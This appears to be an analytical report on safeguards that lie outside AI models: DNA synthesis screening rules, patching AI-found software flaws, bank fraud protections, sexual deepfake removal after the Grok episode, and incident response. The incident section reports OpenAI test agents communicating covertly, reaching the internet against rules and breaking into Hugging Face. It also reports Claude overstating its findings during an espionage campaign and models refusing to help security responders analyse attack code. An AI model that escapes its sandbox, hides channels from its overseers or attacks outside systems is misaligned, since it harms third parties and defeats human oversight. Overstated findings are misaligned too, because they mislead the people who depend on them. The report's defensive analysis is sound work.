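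The evidence on detection also comes from a small community. Developers of screening tools co-wrote both the NIST comparison and the Microsoft-led studies. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author of all of them, now leads Sentinel's programme on DNA security. The developers had to be involved because only they could fix their own tools, and they published unflattering results. But independent tests of suppliers would teach us more than another test of the software by its developers.

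### The new US policy

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). Nucleic acids are DNA and its chemical relative RNA. The policy replaces a 2024 framework, which an executive order of May 2025 had required agencies to revise or replace. Under that framework, recipients of federal life sciences funding had to buy from suppliers that screen, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

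The 2024 framework relied on suppliers to state that they complied. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) advised buyers to look for this statement on a supplier's website or ask for one. Suppliers could also choose their own screening software. The new policy adds outside checks (CITI Program, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*; Nuclear Threat Initiative, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

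| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same |
| How a supplier qualifies | It declares that it follows the framework | It meets federal requirements and appears on a public list of "Adherent Suppliers" |
| Screening software | Supplier's choice, using NIST standards where available | A screener that NIST has verified |
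| Shortest DNA covered | 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Machines that make DNA | Built-in screening due from October 2026 | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Reporting | Suppliers report suspicious orders | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |

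Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test screeners and suppliers by trying to get past them. This testing could eventually provide the missing evidence about suppliers. Reports of flagged orders could also help if the government publishes totals, which would show how often suppliers find something they can't explain.

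The penalties fall mainly on buyers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal funding for up to five years, and the breach can count against their whole institution. Compliance is also a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, so universities will have a strong reason to check what their staff buy. A supplier that breaks the rules can lose its federally funded customers, but this does not threaten suppliers that have no such customers.

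The policy comes into force in stages and won't apply in full until October 2027.

### What the policy leaves out

Its largest gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both kinds of customer might screen everyone, since it needs the verified software anyway. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes this will happen, and thinks it would make it harder for a skilled person acting alone to get dangerous DNA (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by Science). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, points out that nothing requires suppliers to do this, and that those with only private customers have little reason to pay for it.

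This gap matters a lot because someone planning an attack is unlikely to be using federal funding. The policy can still protect against a rogue employee at a funded university or a thief using the university's account. But it affects other customers only if suppliers choose to apply the same checks to them.

Benchtop synthesisers are another gap, because they make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, where no supplier sees the sequence or can refuse the order. The new policy sensibly puts the check in the machine itself, but only in new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but doesn't require it. Joshua and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

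NIST may also lack the money to do its part. Its duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding", and Drew Endy of Stanford University says the agency has a lot to do in a short time without knowing whether the money will arrive. If NIST can't verify screeners on schedule, the policy's main improvement over the 2024 framework will be late. Esvelt expects universities' biosafety officers to have a heavy workload too. He thinks some of the policy's key terms are vague and its minimum length is still too permissive.

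None of these critics thinks the policy is a mistake. Esvelt welcomes it and says it will make misuse harder. Endy calls the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative considers the system workable for the research it covers. They disagree mainly about how much more the government should do, and where. Gronvall thinks screening is necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's priority is to extend screening to the rest of the market.

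### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

Extending screening to private buyers would take a law. Two bipartisan bills are before Congress, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. The Senate bill appears to be the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Republican Tom Cotton introduced with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, that act would require every company selling synthetic DNA to US customers to screen. It would also set up audits and tests in which people try to get dangerous orders past the screening.

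The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine the two bills' strengths. Its preferred law would cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, regardless of who funds the buyer. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test screeners, including on AI-designed sequences. A law would be harder to undo than NSTM-6, which a later administration could revise on its own. The group hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

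Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates, security experts and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The manufacturers have a commercial reason to sign, since a universal rule would bind competitors that skip screening. The AI companies benefit too, because screening reduces the danger from their models' mistakes and other companies pay for it. These interests help explain why the signatories agree, though they don't make the argument wrong. Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) lists industry capture of the rules among the risks policymakers need to manage.

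DNA is easy to ship across borders, so other countries' screening rules also matter. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* reports that the UK, the EU and New Zealand, like the US, have put forward guidance or legislation for systematic screening. There is no single international rule, and a supplier in a country without its own rule may have no obligation to screen.

Access to the American market could partly make up for this. Hopkins argues that if foreign suppliers must screen to sell to US customers, many may start screening without an international treaty. That is plausible for companies that export a lot to the US. But the requirement would do little about suppliers that sell only in their own region, and exporters could still apply weaker checks to customers elsewhere.

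### Risks that never reach a DNA supplier

Screening can only stop a project that needs new DNA from a supplier. Gronvall points out that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch. Some laboratories already hold live pathogens, and researchers share plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry genes between cells. Joshua and colleagues announced a new programme to secure these materials. It also covers contract research companies and automated laboratories that do biological work for clients. The group has also said it would give screening a lower priority if technical change made it much less effective.

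A supplier's customer checks are also weak against scientists at an institution that secretly runs a weapons programme, because the institution will vouch for them. An AI provider's identity checks have the same weakness. Screening is much more useful against someone with no laboratory or employer to explain the order, and this is also the kind of person an AI model might help the most.

In theory, someone could also design a harmful biological construct that borrows nothing from a known pathogen, so list-based software would have nothing to match it to. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* criticises current rules for focusing on known agents and predicts that closing this gap will require AI-powered tools. This is a more distant worry than redesigned proteins, because designing a construct from scratch is much harder than altering something that already works.

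DNA synthesis screening does not protect against chemical weapons, because nerve agents and industrial poisons are made from other chemicals and nobody needs to order DNA to make them. If a model's safeguards fail and it helps someone make one, the comparable protection is control over the sale of the ingredients and equipment, which involves different companies, lists and laws.

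## What defences stand outside the model for hacking, fraud and sexual deepfakes?

Hacking, fraud and sexual deepfakes each usually have to pass a checkpoint that the AI provider doesn't control. A hacker needs a way into the victim's systems, often an unfixed software flaw. A scammer has to get money out of the victim's bank account. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake to humiliate a person usually needs a website that will show it to others.

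### Hacking: more flaws found

Someone has to find a flaw and report it to the software's maintainers, who write and release a fix, called a patch. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the patch, which stops attackers from using the flaw only after it is installed. AI has greatly sped up finding flaws, but fixing them and installing the patches still depend mostly on people.

The CVE catalogue lists publicly recorded security flaws. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker had counted slightly fewer, up from 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck says AI-assisted searching for flaws accounts for most of the increase.

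Most of these flaws never cause any known harm. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compared the number of flaws newly listed as exploited with the number newly published. The ratio fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication, so the two groups aren't the same flaws, and some of this year's will join the exploited list later.

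The share is steady at 1.4%, but the total is growing, so the number of attacks is growing too. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, and Cornelißen gives VulnCheck's total for 2026 as 1,363 by mid-November. If both figures use the same definition, the pace has risen from about 80 a month in the first half to nearly 200 a month since then. Google's much stricter count also rose. In *Google* (2026), Greig reports 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

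Flaws found with AI don't seem to be unusually dangerous. Garrity traced 1,061 of them and found that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that two of 442 flaws credited to Anthropic were exploited, and treats this as evidence that the company exaggerated the danger. But we'd also expect a low rate if defenders found and fixed the flaws first, so the rate doesn't show whether Anthropic exaggerated.

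### Hacking: the queue for fixes

The best public record of what happens after AI finds a flaw comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. It gives selected organisations access to the company's strongest models for finding flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes a running count. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for November 2:

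| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patch released | 629 |

VulnCheck's review is harsher and counts only 217 fixes, the number marked "fixed" in the ledger where Anthropic lists individual findings. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), the ledger had another 4,866 findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers and 193 that it had not yet reported. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. He also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data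 and ends its review by advertising its own products.

The fix rate is about 4% on VulnCheck's count and 12% on Anthropic's. The gap is even wider for new fixes between early September and early November, with 15 on VulnCheck's count and 208 on Anthropic's. The Anthropic figure is the increase from its September total of 421, which Garrity (2026) noted at the time in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

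Both rates are somewhat unfair to the maintainers, because more than half of the reports had arrived since early September. But the backlog is growing by either measure. Maintainers received about 2,800 new reports in those two months, at least 13 for every flaw they fixed.

Much of the delay comes from checking whether a reported flaw is real and serious. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about 17% of the total. The 94.2% includes real flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

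Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he assessed or published, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine were still undecided, according to VulnCheck. Claude also tends to overrate severity. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A volunteer who can't trust the ratings has to read every report to find the urgent ones.

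Stenberg responded by having curl take reports of low and medium severity in public from October 26, so that more people can help. Over 90% of its reports in recent years fell below the "high" level. This is a sensible trade-off, since secrecy matters most for serious flaws, but attackers can read about minor ones before anyone has fixed them.

Checking reports more carefully before sending them seems to help. Cornelißen's small project has reported 120 AI-found flaws to 15 open-source projects, each with evidence the maintainer can reproduce, and by its own count 80% are now fixed. Those figures cover only his own work on a few projects. Checking each finding this way would limit how many Anthropic could send, but 100 reports that lead to 80 fixes protect people better than 1,000 that the maintainer can't keep up with.

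The public ledger also leaves out most of Glasswing's findings. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams as Glasswing Finds 129,000 Flaws* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws across the whole project. Many partners are companies that can fix their own products without telling anyone. In an earlier update, Anthropic said one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Large vendors with paid staff are probably coping much better than the ledger suggests, and considerably better than volunteers.

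### Hacking: installing the patch

A patch protects an organisation only once it is installed, which often takes months. Using data from February 2026, the credit-rating company Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to use, and 107 days for other flaws (Poireault, 2026). Verizon's annual study of data breaches found a lower median, which rose from 32 days to 43, according to the security company Tenable (2026). The two studies don't cover the same organisations or flaws, but both medians exceed a month.

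Attackers are getting faster. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. We can't subtract this from Moody's 87 days because the two medians describe different sets of flaws, but they suggest that many systems are still vulnerable when attacks begin. Attackers were already using about 23% of the exploited flaws by the day they were published, so even an owner who installed every patch immediately could have been too late.

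Releasing a patch can help attackers, because it shows them that the older version has a flaw worth finding. Google's researchers think hackers may now find it easier to use AI on flaws that already have a patch than to discover new ones. Users therefore need to install each patch before attackers exploit the flaw it fixes, and they need to do this hundreds of times if a project releases hundreds of patches.

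Installing everything at once isn't realistic. A patch can break other software, and a hospital can't restart its systems whenever it likes. The low share of exploited flaws makes it possible to set priorities. If an organisation has 1,000 unpatched flaws and they are typical, attackers may be using about 14 of them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a directive in June 2026 that sets deadlines according to four questions:

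- Can people reach the affected system from the internet?
- Are attackers already known to be using the flaw?
- Could they automate the whole attack?
- How much control would they gain?

In the worst case, a federal agency has three days to install the patch and must also check whether someone has already broken in, because the patch doesn't remove an intruder. The directive binds only federal agencies, and a small company may have nobody who can answer the four questions.

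Timely patching is the only defence in this section that reliably prevents the harm. The burden falls on software companies, volunteers and everyone who has to install the patches. AI developers pay for some of the search for vulnerabilities, which is the cheapest part to scale up.

### Hacking: when attackers rebuild their tools

Defenders also try to catch intruders who get in. Antivirus software has traditionally relied on signatures, which are recognisable features of known malware. Once a security company identifies a hostile program, it can send the signature to all its customers. The attackers then have to build something new, which used to take skilled people a lot of time.

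A Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's September 2026 report had automated much of the work of keeping its malware undetected. Anthropic says its attribution fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products had detected the malware. When it was detected, the agents modified and rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it, then prepared it for reuse. People stepped in mainly to refine the process.

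Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They included ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. The group took email records from at least eight organisations and stole a drone maker's vision software.

Anthropic concludes that, at least in theory, AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders". The qualification is fair, because the case involves only one well-organised group, and we don't know from it how often rebuilt malware got past defences that would have stopped the original. Signatures are also still cheap and effective against criminals who reuse old tools. But defenders who depend on them can no longer assume that detecting a capable attacker's malware will keep the attacker away for weeks.

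Detection based on behaviour should hold up better. The group exported whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts, which is unusual on most accounts whichever program does it. An alarm on bulk exports could have reduced how much the group took, though it would not have kept the group out. Limiting how much any one account can read has a similar effect and doesn't depend on recognising the attacker. The victim organisation pays for both measures, and its staff have to deal with false alarms when a colleague exports a mailbox for a good reason.

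### Fraud: checks on the payment

According to Anthropic's August 2025 report, criminals use AI throughout fraud, including to analyse stolen data and create false identities. The scammer still has to get paid, which gives the bank a chance to intervene. Anthropic says its Mythos Preview model helped a bank in Project Glasswing stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made phone calls posing as someone else. This is one case, reported by the company that sells the model, but it shows that a bank can still catch a convincing deception at the payment stage.

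The hardest cases are those where the victim makes the payment, which UK banks call authorised push payment fraud. The victim logs in with the right password from their usual phone, so checks meant to keep thieves out of the account don't help. The UK has unusually strong protections against this fraud and publishes a lot of data on it.

One protection against fraud is to delay suspicious payments. Since October 2024, UK banks have been allowed to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This gives the bank time to call the customer, and the customer time to talk to a friend or relative. If this stops the payment, it prevents the loss completely.

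Banks can't hold payments often, because fraud is a tiny share of them. The UK's main system for instant transfers handles about five billion payments a year, and the trade body UK Finance counted about 186,000 cases of authorised fraud in 2024. If banks' software wrongly held one in every 1,000 legitimate payments, it would hold about five million a year, including some rent payments and house deposits.

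Another protection, confirmation of payee, checks the name the customer types against the name on the receiving account and warns them if they don't match. It helps when a scammer pretends to be the customer's solicitor or tax office. It helps much less in a romance or investment scam, where the victim may have a plausible explanation for paying a stranger.

The UK's six largest banking groups introduced the name check in 2020. Losses from authorised fraud reached £583 million in 2021 and fell to £451 million in 2024, according to UK Finance. We can't tell how much of that fall came from the name check, because banks added other protections over the same years and the pandemic had moved much shopping and social life online.

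### Fraud: who bears the loss

In October 2024, the UK's Payment Systems Regulator began requiring banks to refund most victims of authorised fraud, up to £85,000 per claim and usually within five business days. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. A bank can deduct up to £100, and can refuse customers who were grossly negligent unless they were vulnerable.

The receiving bank previously had little financial reason to care if a scammer was using one of its accounts. Because the cost is now split, it loses money whenever that happens, which gives it more reason to check new customers and close suspicious accounts.

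Victims now get more of their money back. In the rule's first three months, they recovered 86% of the money lost in claims it covered, according to the regulator. In 2023, when refunds were largely voluntary, the figure at the largest banking groups was 67%. The two percentages aren't fully comparable because the newer one excludes claims outside the rule, but that is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

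There is less evidence that the rule prevents fraud. UK Finance reported that losses in the first half of 2025 were 12% higher than a year earlier, although the number of cases fell. Losses might have risen further without the rule, and other changes could have pushed them up. Some critics feared that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. The fall in cases doesn't fit that prediction, but half a year of data is too little to rule it out.

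A refund repays the victim but leaves the scammer with the money, which can pay for the next scam. Banks bear the cost and presumably pass some of it on to their customers. Social media companies don't contribute to UK refunds, though many of the scams begin on their sites. UK Finance says about 70% of authorised fraud cases in 2024 started online. In November 2025, EU lawmakers agreed to make platforms liable to banks in some cases where they leave up fraudulent content after someone reports it. This seems a reasonable way to give platforms a financial reason to act against fraud.

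The UK rule's other weakness is that it covers only transfers between UK accounts, not card payments, cryptocurrency or money sent abroad. Card users often have separate protections, but someone who has sent cryptocurrency to a scam compound in Cambodia will probably never recover it. If bank transfers get safer, scammers have a reason to ask for other kinds of payment, so a fall in bank transfer losses wouldn't prove that fraud overall had fallen.

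### Sexual deepfakes: the Grok episode

A sexual deepfake can do damage as soon as other people see it, and that damage can't be reversed. The main checkpoint outside the model is the website or app that distributes the image. In January 2026, that checkpoint failed on a large scale because the same company controlled both the image generator and the social network.

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to edit pictures that other people had posted. Many users asked Grok to undress the women in these pictures or put them in revealing clothing, and some did the same with pictures of children. Grok often posted the results as public replies, where the woman and her followers could see them.

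The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had posted about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and used a broader definition of "sexualised" than the Times. Neither estimate shows how many of the images were of real people who had not consented, though many women said publicly that this had happened to them.

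X and governments tried several restrictions over the following weeks:

- On January 9, X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. People could still use Grok's separate app and website. The British prime minister's office objected that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.
- Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and lifted their blocks within a few weeks after X promised better safeguards.
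- On January 14, X said it had stopped all users, including subscribers, from using Grok on X to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It also said it would block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal.

Requiring payment has some value, because it deters casual abusers and makes the others easier to identify. But subscribers could carry on, so it was a poor substitute for blocking the edits. When Reuters reporters tested Grok again after the later restrictions were announced, it still produced sexualised images of people, even though the reporters had told it that those people did not consent.

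The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12, and the European Commission opened one two weeks later. By then, Grok had already posted most of the images in those estimates. Both regulators can impose large fines, which gives companies a reason to act sooner next time.

### Sexual deepfakes: matching and removal

Once an image is online, hash matching can help stop it from spreading. Software turns the image into a hash, a short string of characters that identifies it. A platform compares the hash of each new upload with a list of hashes of reported images and can block any upload that matches. Hashes designed for this purpose still match after small changes, such as resizing.

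Adults can use StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity. It computes a hash of the picture on the victim's device, and the charity shares only that hash with participating companies, so the victim doesn't have to send the picture to anyone. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs a similar service, Take It Down, for images of people who were under 18.

Hash matching requires the victim to have a copy of the image, and they may only learn that it exists after others have seen it. It can therefore block an image that someone has threatened to publish, but otherwise it only limits how far and how long the image spreads. It works only on platforms that check the list of hashes. An abuser can also use AI to make a new picture of the same person in seconds, and it won't match the old hash.

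The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 19, 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can penalise platforms that don't comply.

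This duty gives victims a deadline backed by a penalty, which they often lacked before. But 48 hours is long enough for classmates or colleagues to see and save a picture. A process that relies on people reporting images one at a time also can't keep up with mass production. At the rate the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated for January, Grok would have posted more than 500,000 sexualised images in 48 hours.

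Many of the Grok images would probably have fallen outside the duty anyway. The Act covers nudity and sexual acts, and a fake picture of a woman in a bikini usually shows neither. Restrictions on the generator could have stopped those pictures, and a platform can still remove them under its own rules.

The Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how quickly they respond, so outsiders depend on what the platforms and the commission choose to release. The most useful figures would be the share of valid requests met within 48 hours, the share of images that reappeared, and the number of lawful images removed by mistake. Mistaken removals matter because civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation expect people to abuse the system to take down journalism, satire or consensual adult content. Platforms will usually find it safer to delete,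 since they face a deadline and a possible fine, the Act protects them legally when they remove something in good faith, and it sets up no process for the person who posted it to object.

Platforms pay for the staff and software for removing sexual deepfakes, and charities fund part of the image matching. The victim, or someone acting for her, does much of the remaining work: finding the images, proving her identity or the right to act for her, and filing a separate request with each site. Platforms could take over some of this by sharing hashes of the images they remove, so that one successful request also protects her on other sites.

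## What can incident response still save?

Some harm gets past every layer described so far. Incident response means noticing that something has gone wrong, containing it, fixing whatever allowed it, notifying the people who need to know, and learning how to avoid a repeat. The AI provider does part of this work, and victims and the authorities do the rest, though they can often act only if someone tells them.

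Besides banning accounts and updating its filters, a provider can cancel stolen keys, warn victims and inform the authorities. It can also restrict a feature, as X did with Grok's image editing, or withdraw a model. Anthropic's 19-day suspension of Fable 5 shows that withdrawal is feasible, but withdrawing a model also cuts off every honest user. Afterwards, the provider can work out why its safeguards failed and publish what it finds.

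Banning accounts quickly can conflict with investigating the group behind them. An immediate ban on the first suspicious account stops misuse from that account, but it also warns the group, which may abandon its other accounts before investigators find them. Waiting lets investigators learn more about the group, but victims keep losing data in the meantime.

### How much a faster response saves

Suppose a scam costs its victims $10,000 a day. They lose $100,000 if the provider stops it after ten days and $20,000 if the provider stops it after two, so the faster response prevents 80% of the harm.

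A faster response prevents a different share of the harm if the harm isn't steady. If losses double each day because each victim's contacts become the next targets, stopping the scam after two days instead of ten prevents 99.7% of the harm. If losses halve each day because the criminal takes the most valuable data first, it prevents only 25%. If all the harm happens at the first use, a faster response can't reduce the harm to that victim, though it may still protect the next one.

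Slow detection can allow more harm than slow containment. If misuse does the same amount of harm each day, and a provider takes eight days to notice it and two more to contain it, instant containment would prevent 20% of the harm. Noticing the misuse in four days would prevent 40%.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a response to harm that was still happening. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group that it says is sponsored by the Chinese state using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

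Over the next ten days, investigators worked out the extent of the operation. They banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations where they thought it appropriate, and coordinated with the authorities. Anthropic published its account in November, about two months after detecting the campaign.

Ten days is reasonable for an investigation of this size, but the attacks were much faster. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to scan a target, find a flaw, exploit it and explore the systems inside, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. Extracting and sorting a database took another two to six hours. An account that stayed open until the tenth day could therefore have been used for many such attacks. The group lost some time, though, because Claude exaggerated its findings and occasionally claimed to have passwords that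 didn't work.

The bans probably protected organisations that the group hadn't yet broken into, but could do much less for those it had. In the database example, Claude had created a hidden user account that would let the attackers return, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams. Only the victim can delete that account and change its own passwords, so for these organisations the warning probably mattered more than the ban. Anthropic doesn't say how quickly the victims acted on the warning. It also doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't work out how long the group went unnoticed.

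Anthropic then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Its investigators also used Claude extensively to analyse the data, which should help shorten future investigations.

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

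OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI explained that an automated system had flagged the account and that staff had then reviewed it. They considered telling the police but decided against it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) describes the conversations only as raising alarm about possible violent intentions, so it's hard for outsiders to judge that decision.

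The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the attacker got around her ban with a second account, despite systems meant to stop banned users from creating new ones. OpenAI found the account only after the police had released her name.

OpenAI contacted the police after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, as the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). But the company didn't mention its concerns about the attacker at a prearranged meeting with provincial officials the day after the shooting, according to the province's account in Seek Your Sounds. It asked the province for an RCMP contact the day after the meeting.

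That delay may have slowed the police investigation a little, but it couldn't have changed what happened on February 10. The only part of OpenAI's response that might have saved lives was its decision in June. We can't know whether a referral to the police would have prevented the shooting. They would have had eight months to speak to the attacker and her family and to check for weapons, but they might have found no grounds to act.

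### When should a provider tell the police?

OpenAI's rule at the time was to refer a user to the police only if there was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Requiring credibility is sensible, since many people write crime fiction, make dark jokes or describe violent thoughts they will never act on. The imminence requirement is harder to defend, because it rules out referring someone who will attack in eight months, even though the police would have more time to intervene.

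On February 26, OpenAI said it had since changed its policies and would have reported the attacker's messages to the police under the new ones, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). This offers limited reassurance, because it's easy to write a rule that catches a case you already know about. It's harder to tell how many other people OpenAI would report to the police under the new rule.

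A provider that refers users to the police could send many false reports. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning a serious attack. The provider refers 80 of these people and one in 100,000 of the other users. The police receive about 1,080 names, 7% of which belong to people planning an attack. If the provider instead refers one in 10,000 of the other users, the police receive more than 10,000 names, and under 1% belong to people planning an attack. With that many false reports, the police could easily overlook a real one.

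Mistaken referrals also hurt the people reported to the police. OpenAI says it tries not to refer too many users, partly because an unexpected police visit can be distressing. Such a visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. A referral may also name the wrong person if people share an account or someone writes threats in another person's name to get them into trouble.

The objection about surveillance applies even if every referral is correct. To find the few dangerous users, a provider has to scan everyone's conversations and let staff read some of them. People who know this may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including some it might have persuaded to get help. Others may move to a service that doesn't monitor conversations.

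OpenAI was probably right to lower its threshold for referring users to the police. Eight people died after a warning was missed, and a provider that already reviews these conversations to ban people has already intruded on users' privacy. But the provider needn't call the police first in every case. If a threat is serious but not immediate, it could ask threat assessment specialists to review it, or contact a crisis service that can reach the user. It should also publish how many people it refers and, as far as the police will disclose it, how many referrals turned out to be justified. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can judge whether the threshold is right.

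### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Nobody told the agents to do this, so it wasn't misuse, but responders faced much the same problems as with a human attacker. Both companies have published unusually detailed accounts, mainly OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

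| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, both against the rules | |
| July 5–8 | Security staff respond to an outage, remove exposed passwords and keys, and rebuild the affected software | |
| July 9–13 | Agents attack outside systems without OpenAI noticing | Agents break in and spread through several clusters of servers |
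| By July 16 | Agents have turned back to OpenAI's own network | The company detects and contains the intrusion, tells the police and publishes a disclosure |
| July 19 | A security alert leads staff to start stopping the tests | |
| July 20 | Staff connect the alert to the Hugging Face attack | |
| July 21 | The company says publicly that its models were responsible | |

OpenAI had the first chance to stop this, because some of its staff saw warning signs in late May. But the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. Rebuilding the software happened to erase the board, but by July 8 the agents had set up a new one and found another way onto the internet. The security team had repaired the damage it knew about but hadn't recognised that the agents were causing the problem.

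Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Fortune (2026) dates the attack to July 9–13, so OpenAI's alert came ten days after it began and six days after it ended. The agents gained administrator control over several of Hugging Face's clusters in under 13 hours, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Much of this happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

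For a few days, the two companies investigated the same incident separately. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Willison describes how OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20 for help cancelling some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. That was how OpenAI realised its own agents were the attackers. Hugging Face was right to go public before it had a complete explanation, because its users could start replacing their access keys immediately.

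Model-level safeguards hindered the response. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. It first tried commercial models, but they blocked the requests because these contained real attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access through its programme for vetted security users. Providers could approve likely responders in advance, since an organisation under attack has no time to apply.

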